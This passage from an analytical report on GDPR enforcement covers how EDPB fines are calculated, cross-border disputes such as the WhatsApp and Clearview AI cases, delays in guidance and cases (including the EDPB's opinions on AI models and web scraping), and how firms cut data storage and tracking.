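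A subsidiary with €300 million in turnover would face the fixed maximum of €20 million on its own, but a maximum of €800 million if it belonged to a group with €20 billion in turnover. According to the EDPB, if a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, an authority may presume that the two form one undertaking unless the companies produce evidence that the subsidiary acts independently. If the parent owns less, the authority must show that it actually exercised decisive influence over the subsidiary.

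The relevant turnover is from the financial year before the final decision, even if the breach happened much earlier. If a large firm's sales double during a long inquiry, its maximum fine doubles too.

### Five steps to a fine

The EDPB's guidelines set out a common five-step method for calculating fines. The authority first identifies the conduct and counts the breaches. If the same or linked processing breaks several provisions, the total fine may not exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. When conduct breaches both a principle and a more specific article, the authority can count both only if the principle covers something the article doesn't. An authority that cites the principles in Article 5 out of habit should therefore have to consider what they add.

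In the second step, the authority sets a starting amount. It identifies which of the two legal maximums applies and rates the seriousness of the breach as low, medium or high. The rating depends on the nature, purpose and scale of the processing, how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected and how badly, whether the firm acted intentionally, and how sensitive the data were. Each rating corresponds to a share of the legal maximum.

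| Seriousness | Share of legal maximum | Share of turnover, for breach of a principle by a firm above €500 million | The EDPB's example of the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–10% | 0–0.4% | An online store answers 5% of requests for personal data up to three months late |
| Medium | 10–20% | 0.4–0.8% | Hospital staff who change departments can still open their old department's patient files |
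| High | 20–100% | 0.8–4% | A phone company gives 4 million customers' numbers to marketers against its data protection officer's advice |

The hospital broke the security duty in Article 32, which has the lower maximum fine, so its starting amount would be half the percentage of turnover shown in the table.

The authority may then reduce the starting amount for a smaller firm. In one EDPB example, a dating app with a turnover of €500,000 sold sensitive data about its users. The starting range for a highly serious breach is €4 million to €20 million, which is far too high for a company this small, so the authority cuts it to 0.25% of that range, or €10,000 to €50,000. Firms with a turnover above €500 million get no reduction, because their legal maximum already reflects their size.

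In the third step, the authority raises or lowers the amount for the firm's past and present behaviour. A previous breach and any profit from the current one count against the firm. A clean record and ordinary cooperation are neutral because both are expected of every firm, but a firm may get a reduction for acting quickly to limit the harm, especially if it does so before it learns of the inquiry. The EDPB sets no percentages for these adjustments. In one of its hypothetical cases, a sports club already fined for its fingerprint scanners has its starting amount for using facial recognition raised from €2 million to €2.6 million.

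In the fourth step, the authority checks that the fine does not exceed the legal maximum. In the last step, it asks whether the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and may adjust it again. It can apply a multiplier to strengthen deterrence. It can also reduce the fine if paying it would irretrievably endanger the firm's survival, but poor finances alone do not justify a reduction.

### A worked example

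Suppose a navigation company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion records the exact position of 30 million users all day for two years, although it needs their position only while they are following a route. The authority finds only a breach of data minimisation. It concludes that the company was negligent, because nobody there had asked whether the app needed the extra data. The company had been fined for a similar breach two years earlier, but it deleted the surplus data before it learned of the inquiry.

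| Step | Calculation | Where discretion enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the conduct | One practice and one breach | Deciding whether other provisions also apply |
| 2. Find the starting amount | The legal maximum is 4% of €20 billion, or €800 million. A medium rating gives a range of €80 million to €160 million. The authority chooses 15% of the maximum, or €120 million | Choosing the rating and the point within its range |
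| 3. Adjust for behaviour | Add €30 million for the earlier breach and subtract €10 million for the deletion, giving €140 million | Choosing both amounts, for which the guidelines set no scale |
| 4. Check the maximum | €140 million is below €800 million | None |
| 5. Check the effect | The authority considers the sum sufficient and leaves it at €140 million | Deciding whether to adjust the fine again, and by how much |

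The final fine is 0.7% of turnover and 17.5% of the legal maximum. Another authority might rate the seriousness of the same breach as high, because the EDPB lists location data among the types whose exposure can cause immediate distress. It might then start at 30% of the maximum, or €240 million. The same adjustments for behaviour would bring the fine to €260 million. If the authority then added 50% for deterrence, the company would owe €390 million. That is nearly three times the first authority's fine, though both authorities would have followed the guidelines.

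The EDPB accepts such differences. It aimed to harmonise the starting points and the method, and left the outcome to each authority's judgement. Its ratings narrow the choice of starting amount considerably for minor breaches but very little for serious ones, because the band for serious breaches covers four-fifths of the range. An authority must explain its rating, the turnover it used and the factors it weighed, but it need not disclose the exact starting amount or how much each factor added. The navigation company might therefore never learn how much its earlier breach added to its fine, and other firms could not work out from the decision what a similar breach would cost them.

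## Do regulators apply the principles consistently?

The two authorities in the navigation example agreed that the company had broken the data minimisation principle and disagreed only about the fine. Real authorities can also interpret a principle differently, or differ in how willing they are to open a case and see it through. A firm that faces two interpretations of "transparent" cannot tell what the law requires. If authorities disagree only about the fine, the firm knows what to do but not how much it would pay for failing to do it. If an authority rarely acts, its interpretation and the size of its fines matter little.

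### WhatsApp and the meaning of transparency

In the case of Meta's WhatsApp, authorities disagreed over a principle and then settled the matter. In December 2018 Ireland's DPC opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough how it used people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The inquiry also covered people who had never used the service. When users let the app search their phone's address book, WhatsApp collected the numbers of contacts who were not on WhatsApp. It then replaced each number with a "lossy hash", a code that several numbers might share.

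In December 2020 the DPC sent its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which is the first step in the dispute procedure. The DPC had found breaches of the transparency rules in Articles 12 to 14 and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected. Objections are due within four weeks and must be "relevant and reasoned", so an authority has to explain what is wrong with the draft and why the error matters.

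A lead authority that accepts an objection revises its draft and circulates it again, this time for two weeks. If it rejects the objection, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB. The DPC tried to find a compromise, failed, and referred the case on 3 June 2021. The EDPB then had one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, or two months if the matter was complex. After that, a simple majority would have been enough. The EDPB rules only on the objections, not the whole case. It adopted Binding Decision 1/2021 on 28 July, and the DPC had a month to turn this into a final decision. On 2 September, the DPC announced a fine of €225 million, at least four and a half times what it had proposed.

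Several disagreements led to the increase. The DPC's draft had found no separate breach of the transparency principle in Article 5. The EDPB found that WhatsApp had breached it because its violations of Articles 12 to 14 were so serious and extensive, though it held that violating those articles does not automatically breach the principle. The DPC attributed €90 million of the final fine to this breach. The EDPB also decided that the hashed numbers were still personal data, because WhatsApp could link them to individuals.

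The remaining disagreements concerned the penalty. The DPC had used turnover only to calculate the legal maximum, while the EDPB held that turnover also affects how large a fine must be to deter. The EDPB told the DPC to consider every breach, not only the most serious, and cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. It later included its positions on fines in the five-step method that all authorities now share. WhatsApp has challenged the EDPB's decision in the EU courts.

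Between 2020 and 2023 the EDPB settled nine disputes in this way. Eight concerned Irish draft decisions, partly because Ireland supervises many large technology companies. The ninth concerned a French draft decision on the hotel group Accor, and it too ended in a higher fine than the lead authority had proposed.

Zhou (2025), in *From Data Processing to Artificial Intelligence*, uses another of the nine, the dispute over whether Meta could rely on a contract for personalised advertising, as evidence that national authorities interpret the GDPR inconsistently. The objecting authorities complained that the DPC's reading would reduce the GDPR to "a pro forma instrument". But the EDPB's ruling replaced the two readings with one that applied in every member state, which is the purpose of the procedure. A stronger criticism is that the procedure can correct only the disagreements that reach it,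 which excludes purely national cases and complaints that never lead to a draft decision.

Until recently, it was also unclear what happened if the lead authority left a question out of its inquiry. In its December 2022 decisions on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the EDPB objected that the DPC had not examined whether the companies used sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. It ordered the DPC to investigate further and prepare new drafts. The DPC asked the EU's General Court to annul those orders, arguing that the EDPB could settle a dispute about a draft but not direct a national authority's investigations.

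The General Court rejected the DPC's case on 29 January 2025. It held that an objection may concern gaps as well as mistakes in the lead authority's analysis, and that the EDPB may order the authority to fill those gaps. Otherwise, a lead authority could avoid being overruled on a difficult question by leaving it out of its analysis. But the EDPB still has no investigators of its own, so it must rely on the lead authority to carry out an inquiry that the authority did not want.

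### Clearview AI, judged seven times

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from websites and social media. Its software turns each face into numbers describing the face's geometry, and police forces and security agencies pay to search the resulting database. An officer uploads a photograph of a stranger and receives photographs of similar faces, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb.

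Clearview has no establishment in the EU, so the one-stop-shop does not apply and the company has no lead authority. Each authority judged it independently, and the EDPB could not use the procedure from the WhatsApp case to reconcile the results. The results are easier to compare because four campaign groups filed similar complaints in Austria, Britain, France, Greece and Italy on 27 May 2021 (Privacy International, *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*). Authorities in Hamburg and the Netherlands also ruled on the company.

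| Country | Date | Article 5 principles cited | Fine | Paid or enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | 2021 | None; the case concerned the right to erasure | None | No fine to collect |
| Italy | February 2022 | Lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; storage limitation | €20 million | No |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | Lawfulness, fairness and transparency; storage limitation | £7.55 million | No, Clearview is contesting it in court |
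| Greece | July 2022 | Lawfulness and transparency; accountability | €20 million | No |
| France | October 2022 | None | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | No |
| Austria | May 2023 | Lawfulness, fairness and transparency; purpose limitation; data minimisation | None | No fine to collect |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | €30.5 million | No |

The authorities cited different principles against Clearview, but their reasoning differed less. Clearview keeps its photographs indefinitely, which Italy's authority treated as a breach of storage limitation, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022). Austria's authority treated the same practice as a breach of data minimisation. It also found that a search engine for faces serves a completely different purpose from the one people had in publishing their pictures, according to the EDPB's *Decision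 by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). The Greek decision cited accountability, while the French one relied only on specific articles and still led to a €20 million fine, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). No authority found that Clearview had complied with a principle that another found it had breached. Every authority that fined Clearview found that it had no legal ground for using the photographs, as did Austria's.

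The penalties varied far more. Austria's authority ordered Clearview to erase one complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU, but did not impose a fine or a general ban. In noyb's *Clearview AI data use deemed illegal in Austria, however no fine issued* (2023), a noyb lawyer objected that everyone else in Austria was probably in the same position as the complainant. Italy and Greece fined Clearview, banned it from processing the data of people in their territory, and ordered it to delete what it had. Whether a deletion order covers one person or a whole country matters much more in practice than the difference between two fines.

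Even the three identical fines are weak evidence of agreement. The legal maximum for a company of Clearview's size is €20 million, so authorities that wanted to fine it more would all have imposed the same fine. The Dutch authority went higher, apparently by penalising several breaches separately. The EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* reports a total of €30.5 million and four orders that carry further penalties if Clearview disobeys. The British authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), provisionally proposed just over £17 million but eventually imposed less than half of that.

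These differing decisions have cost Clearview little. In October 2025 noyb put the French, Greek, Italian and Dutch fines at roughly €100 million in total. It reported that Clearview had challenged none of them and that the authorities had found no way to enforce them. Fortune (2024) reported that when France fined the company in 2022, its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that it had no clients or premises there and was not subject to EU privacy law. France imposed an additional €5.2 million penalty because Clearview failed to show that it had obeyed the order to stop processing people's data and delete it.

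Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision in time and so lost its right to appeal, but its chief legal officer called the fine "unenforceable" (Claims Journal, *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog Over ‘Illegal Database’*, 2024). *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová's Czech article on facial recognition, reports that the Greek authority could not even deliver its decision to the company. A firm that ignores every fine has little reason to care whether the fines are consistent. noyb has since filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The managers could face prison, and might find the law harder to ignore if they travel to Europe.

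Britain is the only country where Clearview went to court. In October 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine without considering whether the company had broken any principle. The tribunal accepted that data protection law could apply to a foreign company like Clearview, but held that its services to foreign police and security agencies fell outside the activities the law covers.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. Its summary of the decision, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), explains that the exclusion for state activities covers only matters that member states have reserved to themselves, so a private company does not escape the law by selling to foreign governments. The GDPR also applies to a company with no local establishment if its processing relates to monitoring people's behaviour. The tribunal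 decided that passively collecting and sorting data with software for later profiling can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching, and that a company is also covered if its customers do the monitoring.

Clearview obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal began hearing the case on 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company disputes that it monitors anyone's behaviour, that its work relates to its customers' monitoring, and that the law covers services to foreign states. Privacy International, which supports the regulator in court, argues that the last point would not matter if the judges find that Clearview itself does the monitoring. Clearview also argues that an order to delete its data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*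 (Burt, 2026). If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview breached the principles, which no British court has ruled on in the more than four years since the fine.

### Which authorities act

Differences in regulators' willingness to act are harder to measure. In mid-2026, CMS's Enforcement Tracker listed 543 fines in Italy and 93 in Greece, but both countries had about nine fines per million residents. Spain had about 21 per million, partly because it discloses its fines more fully.

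The size of fines gives a different ranking. By January 2026 Ireland had issued about €4 billion in fines, more than half the European total, nearly all of it in about a dozen decisions against large platforms. Euronews' *Another Big Tech fine* (2026) reports a further €403 million DPC fine against Google. Ireland can look like Europe's toughest regulator when measured by total fines, but one of its most reluctant when measured by the share of cases that end in a fine. The EDPB also forced the DPC to increase some of its largest fines, so their size does not reflect the DPC's severity alone.

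Budgets and staff explain only some of the differences in enforcement between regulators. In 2024, Ireland's DPC and France's CNIL each had a budget of between €25 million and €30 million and roughly 250 to 300 staff. According to their annual reports, the DPC concluded 11 inquiries that year and imposed €652 million in fines, while the CNIL issued 87 sanctions worth €55 million. The DPC spends much of its effort on cross-border inquiries into very large companies. The CNIL settles many small cases through a simplified procedure that caps fines at €20,000, and its total includes penalties under privacy rules other than the GDPR. Regulators with similar resources can therefore report very different totals even when both enforce diligently.

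Some contrasts are hard to explain by workload alone. Portugal's authority opened thousands of proceedings in 2025 but issued two fines. The Dutch authority had the lowest rate of fines in noyb's comparison, yet it imposed the largest of the fines against Clearview. It may be saving fines for a few serious cases, which is a defensible policy. But a Dutch firm with an ordinary breach is then much less likely to be fined than a Slovak one.

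Authorities have also taken different approaches to AI. Slaughter and May describe how Italy's Garante suspended access to the chatbots Replika and ChatGPT, then fined Replika's developer €5 million and ChatGPT's developer €15 million. An Italian court has since annulled the ChatGPT fine. Over the same period, the Irish authority worked with leading technology firms on how they trained their language models, including Meta's plan to train on public posts. The ICO held similar talks with Meta.

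This difference may not be one of temperament, because the Garante was dealing with products already in use, while the Irish authority could discuss Meta's plan before training began. Separating an authority's willingness to act from the facts of its cases would require many pairs of similar firms doing similar things in different countries. Clearview is the closest example, but the Austrian authority was answering one person's complaint, while the Italian authority had also opened its own inquiry. The published figures show that outcomes differ widely, but not how much of the difference is unjustified.

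### Earlier agreement, and the case for some variation

In November 2025 the EU adopted Regulation 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases and will apply from 2 April 2027. Under the GDPR, other authorities might not see the lead authority's reasoning until it issues a draft decision, after years of investigation. The new regulation requires the lead authority to send them an early summary of the key issues, including the intended scope of the inquiry, so that they can comment while the inquiry is still easy to change. In the Meta cases, other authorities could then have raised the dispute over sensitive data before the DPC wrote its drafts.

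The regulation also sets common requirements for admitting a complaint, so that one country's authority cannot reject a complaint on a formality when another would accept it. It gives both sides clearer rights to be heard. The lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Simpler cases have a 12-month limit. These rules may reduce disagreements over what a principle means and make it easier to see when an authority fails to act. They do little about differences in fines, since they keep the EDPB's flexible method for setting them, and they give authorities no new way to collect money from a company like Clearview.

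Making every authority decide alike from the start would also remove one way of catching mistakes. A single regulator's first reading of an unsettled principle may be wrong, and objections from other countries can reveal that. If the DPC had been the only authority for Meta, its view that a contract could justify personalised advertising would have stood unless a court overturned it. The disagreement forced both sides to give reasons, much like the "regulatory conversations" Black recommends, except that here the regulators were arguing with one another.

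The EDPB gave no binding instruction on Clearview's scraping of faces, but several authorities still reached the same conclusion about it. This suggests that the law was clearer than its general wording implies. The agreement is weaker evidence, though, because campaign groups gave five of the authorities much the same arguments on the same day.

Variation between regulators is useful only if somebody compares the results and settles which reading applies. The WhatsApp dispute ended with a reading that every authority had to follow, but nobody has reconciled Austria's order to erase one person's data with Italy's order covering a whole country. The AI Act largely avoids this problem for general-purpose models by giving the Commission sole power to enforce their developers' duties, but this leaves no national authorities to object when the Commission's first reading is wrong.

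## How long do guidance and decisions take?

Firms learn what a principle requires mainly from official guidance and from decisions against other firms, and under the GDPR both have often taken years. The WhatsApp dispute gave every authority the same interpretation of transparency, but only 33 months after the Irish inquiry opened, which was too late to help a firm writing a privacy notice in 2018.

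### The guidance lag

The guidance lag is the time between a duty taking effect, or a new technology arriving, and official guidance on what the duty requires. Some subjects had no lag. The timeline *GDPR at 10* records that when the law began to apply on 25 May 2018, the EDPB endorsed 16 guidelines by its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, including guidance on automated decisions and on assessing high-risk processing. Guidance on other subjects took much longer, as the table shows to the nearest month.

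| Subject | Starting point | First draft | Final text | Months to final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection by design | GDPR applies, 25 May 2018 | 13 November 2019 (18 months) | 20 October 2020 | 29 |
| Deceptive design in social media | GDPR applies | 14 March 2022 (46 months) | 14 February 2023 | 57 |
| Calculating fines | GDPR applies | 12 May 2022 (48 months) | 24 May 2023 | 60 |
| Legitimate interests | GDPR applies | 8 October 2024 (76 months) | Still a draft in May 2026 | More than 95 |
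| AI models (Opinion 28/2024) | ChatGPT's launch, 30 November 2022 | No public draft | 17 December 2024 | 25 |
| Scraping for generative AI | ChatGPT's launch | 7 July 2026 (43 months) | Still a draft | More than 48 |

Public consultation took only about a year for each of the three finished guidelines. Most of the wait came before the EDPB published a draft. By comparison, the EU published the AI Act's Code of Practice for general-purpose models a few weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

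The longest wait is for final guidance on "legitimate interests", a legal ground in Article 6. It lets a firm use personal data without consent if the firm needs the data for a legitimate purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Private firms often rely on it when they scrape websites for AI training data. The EDPB planned a final version in its *Work Programme 2026–2027* (2026), but in May its *Legal basis* page still listed only the draft.

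Even a draft can be useful, though. PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest* describes an EDPB report that used the draft as its main framework for reviewing cross-border decisions about legitimate interests. Most of the firms in those decisions had failed at weighing their own interests against people's rights.

The draft guidelines on web scraping were open for comment until 30 October 2026. The law firm Reed Smith, in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, did not expect a final version before the end of the year.

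### What Opinion 28/2024 settled

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) was its first Europe-wide framework for AI models. Ireland's DPC requested it on 4 September 2024, noting that national authorities had no common position. The GDPR gives the EDPB eight weeks to answer such a request, plus up to six more for complex questions, and the EDPB took just under fourteen. Of the 25 months between ChatGPT's launch and the opinion, 21 passed before any authority formally requested one. The EDPB can evidently work quickly when the law sets a deadline, at least if it may answer in general terms.

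| Question | What the EDPB settled | What it left to each case |
|---|---|---|
| Is a model trained on personal data anonymous? | Not automatically. The likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining them through queries, must be insignificant | Whether a particular model passes |
| Can a developer rely on legitimate interests? | Possibly, if the interest is lawful, clear and real, no less intrusive method would serve it, and people's rights do not outweigh it | Whether a developer meets these conditions, and which safeguards are enough |
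| What follows if the training was unlawful? | Authorities may fine the developer or order it to erase the data or even the model. If the model is anonymous, its later operation is unaffected | Whether the unlawfulness carries over when a model still contains personal data |

Whether a model is anonymous matters because the GDPR does not apply to the operation of a model that involves no personal data. A model is not exempt just because it consists of numbers, since someone may still be able to recover information about a person from them. Some models can never count as anonymous, such as one tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. For other models, an authority must examine the developer's evidence, including how it limited personal data in training and how well the model resists attempts to extract that data.

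The EDPB's answer on legitimate interests is less definite. Authorities should consider whether people could reasonably expect a developer to use their data, which depends on where the data were posted, the site's privacy settings and whether people know the data are online. A developer can strengthen its case by skipping sites that object to scraping or by letting people opt out before collection starts. But the EDPB did not say which combination of measures would be enough, and it expected the appropriate measures to change quickly.

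The EDPB also left five subjects out of its analysis, including data protection by design and sensitive data. Omitting sensitive data was a particular problem because the Court of Justice had held in 2023 that if a firm collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together in bulk and cannot separate them, a single sensitive item makes the processing unlawful unless an exception applies. Anyone scraping a large part of the web will almost certainly collect some sensitive data.

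The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) returned to the problem nineteen months later. The draft suggests that an earlier Court of Justice ruling, *GC and Others*, may cover sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally, provided that the developer takes measures to prevent the collection and spread of such data. Whether the ruling applies still depends on the case. The draft is more concrete about minimisation and recommends precise collection criteria, filters, and synthetic data where possible.

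Developers may not know whose data they have scraped. The EDPB concedes that it is then "not obvious how to meet the principle of accountability", but still insists that they meet it. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a legal commentary, welcomes the EDPB's candour about such limits but objects that its requirements do not always reflect them. That criticism seems fair on accountability, because the EDPB does not explain how a developer can overcome the difficulty.

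### How long cases take

The complaints that noyb filed against Facebook and Instagram on the GDPR's first day led to fines four years and seven months later. Other large cross-border cases have taken between two and almost seven years.

| Case | Started | Outcome announced | Approximate months | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, children's accounts | Inquiry, September 2021 | September 2023 | 24 | €345 million |
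| WhatsApp, transparency | Inquiry, December 2018 | September 2021 | 33 | €225 million |
| Meta, data transfers to the United States | Inquiry, August 2020 | May 2023 | 33 | €1.2 billion |
| TikTok, data transfers to China | Inquiry, September 2021 | May 2025 | 44 | €530 million |
| Facebook and Instagram, advertising | Complaints, 25 May 2018 | January 2023 | 55 | €390 million |
| Uber, automated decisions about drivers | Complaint, 2020 | August 2026 | 68–80 | €825 million |
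| Google, location data | Inquiry, February 2020 | September 2026 | 80 | €403 million |
| Tinder, requests for personal data | Inquiry, January 2020 | November 2026 | 82 | €11 million |

The dates for Uber come from the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), those for Google from an EDPB notice reposted by the certification scheme Europrivacy, and those for Tinder from the Data Protection Commission (2026).

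These figures probably understate the wait. Some start when the authority opened its inquiry, although people had complained earlier. Maximilian Schrems, for example, first complained about Facebook's transfers to the United States in 2013, under the GDPR's predecessor. The table also omits cases that are still open. Ireland opened an inquiry into Google's advertising in May 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Complaints Trigger Google Privacy Probe By Ireland's Watchdog*. In April 2026, the inquiry was still on the DPC's list of "legacy" cases to finish, according to *Irish privacy watchdog seeks to finalize 'legacy' cases in 2026, commissioner says* (Newman, 2026).

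Authorities close the typical complaint much faster. Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*, which summarises a 2024 European Commission report, gives a median of one to twelve months from receiving a complaint to closing it, depending on the authority. But authorities receive more than 100,000 complaints a year, and many are simple enough to settle amicably.

noyb's figures give the opposite impression. Authorities had not decided 85.9% of its more than 800 cases, and noyb had been waiting over eighteen months in more than 58% of them. At the Austrian authority, where noyb files many complaints that other countries then handle, its closed cases had taken an average of two years and one month, according to noyb's *DSB (Austria)*. noyb picks difficult cases against large companies, so its averages say little about the ordinary complaint. They are a better guide to how long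 it takes to test a disputed principle.

### Why the large cases are slow

In the WhatsApp case, the DPC spent 24 of the 33 months producing a draft decision. The dispute with other authorities and the final decision took the other nine. Much of an inquiry consists of gathering evidence, putting provisional findings to the firm and answering its objections, and an authority that rushes these steps gives the firm grounds for appeal.

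Firms can also go to court before an inquiry ends. Meta's challenge led the Irish High Court to halt the inquiry into the company's data transfers to the United States until May 2021, which accounts for roughly eight of the inquiry's 33 months. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a rise in lawsuits by companies over the opening and conclusion of cross-border inquiries.

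Sometimes authorities cannot agree because their national courts disagree. In August 2021, noyb helped someone complain to the Austrian authority about a cookie banner used by VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster. The Belgian authority, which led the case, wanted to dismiss the complaint because a Brussels court had treated similar noyb complaints as an abuse of rights. The Austrian authority objected because Austrian case law rejected that argument. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* reports that the EDPB overturned the dismissal in a decision published in July 2026. After almost five years, the Belgian authority still had to assess the substance of the complaint.

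Limited staffing makes these delays worse. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and concluded four large inquiries that year. New cases, which include requests for advice, rose by 45% to 16,160, while the number it concluded rose by only 12%. The DPC attributes part of the increase to people using AI to write complaints, and the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints* reports that contacts rose further in early 2026. A slow inquiry can also hold up many people's complaints at once. In 2023, 22% of the DPC's open cross-border complaints were waiting for an inquiry to finish (Data Protection Commission, 2023).

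Vague principles are probably not the main cause of the delays. The Uber case was among the slowest, even though it rested on specific articles about automated decisions and the information firms must provide. AFP reported in the Chicago Star that the Austrian authority took five and a half years to decide a noyb complaint that YouTube had not given a user access to his data. Cross-border procedures do not explain every delay either. Ireland's DPC did not decide a purely national case about a ransomware attack on a hospital in Tullamore until June 2026, more than seven years after the attack.

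Some cases go faster without a lead authority. noyb also complained about Google on the GDPR's first day, and France's CNIL fined the company €50 million eight months later, in January 2019. The CNIL could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet control the processing. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020, according to Hunton's *French Highest Administrative Court Upholds 50 Million Euro Fine Against Google*.

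The new deadlines for draft decisions, which apply from April 2027, address the longest stage. The WhatsApp draft would have met them only by using most of the extension allowed for complex cases. But Mondaq's *Cross Border Processing Complaints* points out that a decision remains valid even if the authority misses the deadline.

### Enforcement before guidance

Authorities have repeatedly enforced principles before the EDPB explained them. In October 2019, Berlin's authority fined Deutsche Wohnen, partly for breaching the duty of data protection by design. The EDPB published its first draft guidance on that duty the following month. The company already knew of the authority's objections, so it did not need general guidance to see the problem. Ireland's DPC announced Meta's €1.2 billion fine two days before the EDPB adopted its final guidelines on calculating fines.

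The same happened with AI. Italy's Garante suspended ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, more than a year and a half before Opinion 28/2024. Within weeks OpenAI added age checks, a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

Guidance did not lead to many decisions either. In March 2026, fifteen months after the Opinion, Italy's authority was still the only one to have published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, and a court had just annulled it. A lack of guidance cannot explain the delay over those fifteen months. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that OpenAI's new Irish subsidiary may have stalled other countries' investigations by bringing the company under the one-stop-shop.

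Late guidance therefore makes fines harder to justify, but it does not make a principle unenforceable. A firm can argue more convincingly that it was not negligent if nobody had yet explained the duty, but that argument does not affect orders, which need no proof of fault.

Guidance published early may not fit later technology. In Opinion 28/2024 the EDPB referred authorities to the Working Party's 2014 text on anonymisation, which sets out a test of whether someone could single out a person in a dataset, link records about them or infer facts about them. The EDPB acknowledged that AI models usually contain no separate records to single out or link, so authorities had to adapt a test designed for databases. According to Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, new guidelines on anonymisation followed in July 2026.

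Decisions can become outdated too. The DPC's 2026 decision on Google's location data covers three features as they worked between May 2018 and February 2020. It clarifies what fairness required of Google then, but other firms had to design location features for six years without it.

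## How have firms responded?

Firms had to decide how to comply with the GDPR years before most of the guidance and decisions arrived. Many kept less data and cut back on tracking, but some of those cuts lasted only months. Most websites with a consent banner still gave visitors no button for refusing. It is hard to tell how much of this the principles caused, because they took effect on the same day as the GDPR's more specific rules.

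### Storing less data

The strongest evidence that conduct changed comes from a cloud provider's records. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) studied 37,304 of the provider's customers. It compared firms that used only European data centres with firms in the same industry that used only American ones and had used the cloud about as much. Storage in the two groups had followed similar trends until May 2018. Over the next two years, the European firms' storage fell by 26% relative to the American firms', and their computing by 15%. Because these figures are relative, some European firms may have kept adding data, but more slowly.

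The result held when Demirer and colleagues excluded firms that used web services, so changes to cookie banners cannot explain all of it. It also held among start-ups, which rarely have their own servers to move data to.

The data minimisation and storage limitation principles require firms to keep less data, and several specific duties indirectly give them reason to do the same. A firm must secure and document every record it holds, and erase it on request. Demirer and colleagues estimate that these burdens, together with the risk of penalties after a breach, raised the cost of data by 22% on average. A firm that deletes old files to save on security complies with the storage limitation principle, perhaps without having considered it. The researchers could not see which data firms had given up. They also excluded multinationals, including the platforms that have received the largest fines.

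### Tracking fell, then recovered

Most websites rely on outside vendors for advertising, audience measurement and social media buttons, and a visitor's browser often sends those vendors personal data. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) recorded the vendors on more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. Three-quarters of the fall came within two days of the deadline, according to their 2022 working paper, *Privacy & market concentration*.

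By the end of 2018, vendor use was back to its earlier level, although advertising vendors, which had lost the most at first (24%), were still down 6%. Some of the recovery may have been ordinary growth, since websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and the researchers had no clean control group. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that until then websites and vendors decided for themselves what counted as compliance. This looks like what Black warned would happen to a principle that nobody enforces.

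Other studies agree that tracking fell early on but differ on how long the fall lasted. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, a study of more than 110,000 websites, reports large cuts in the first six months, even on sites that the GDPR did not bind. Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues (2022) found that websites offering content to readers reduced third-party cookies at first but later reversed the cuts. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) covers a longer period, from May 2017 to December 2019, and compares publishers subject to the GDPR with a control group outside its reach, 294 publishers in total. Tracking increased in both groups, but publishers subject to the GDPR each had about four fewer trackers than they would have had without it, a reduction of 14.79%.

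The reduction was largest among trackers that collect and share personal data and small among advertising trackers. So the GDPR probably slowed the growth of tracking for at least a year and a half without reversing it.

The principles plausibly explain some of this. A website that drops a vendor it does not need is minimising data, whether or not it asks visitors for consent. Johnson and colleagues also found that the market shifted towards the largest vendors regardless of whether sites asked for consent, which suggests that website owners, not their visitors, were choosing the vendors. However, no study has isolated the effect of Article 5, and the threat of very large fines also applied to breaches of the rules on legal grounds for processing data.

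### Consent banners and symbolic compliance

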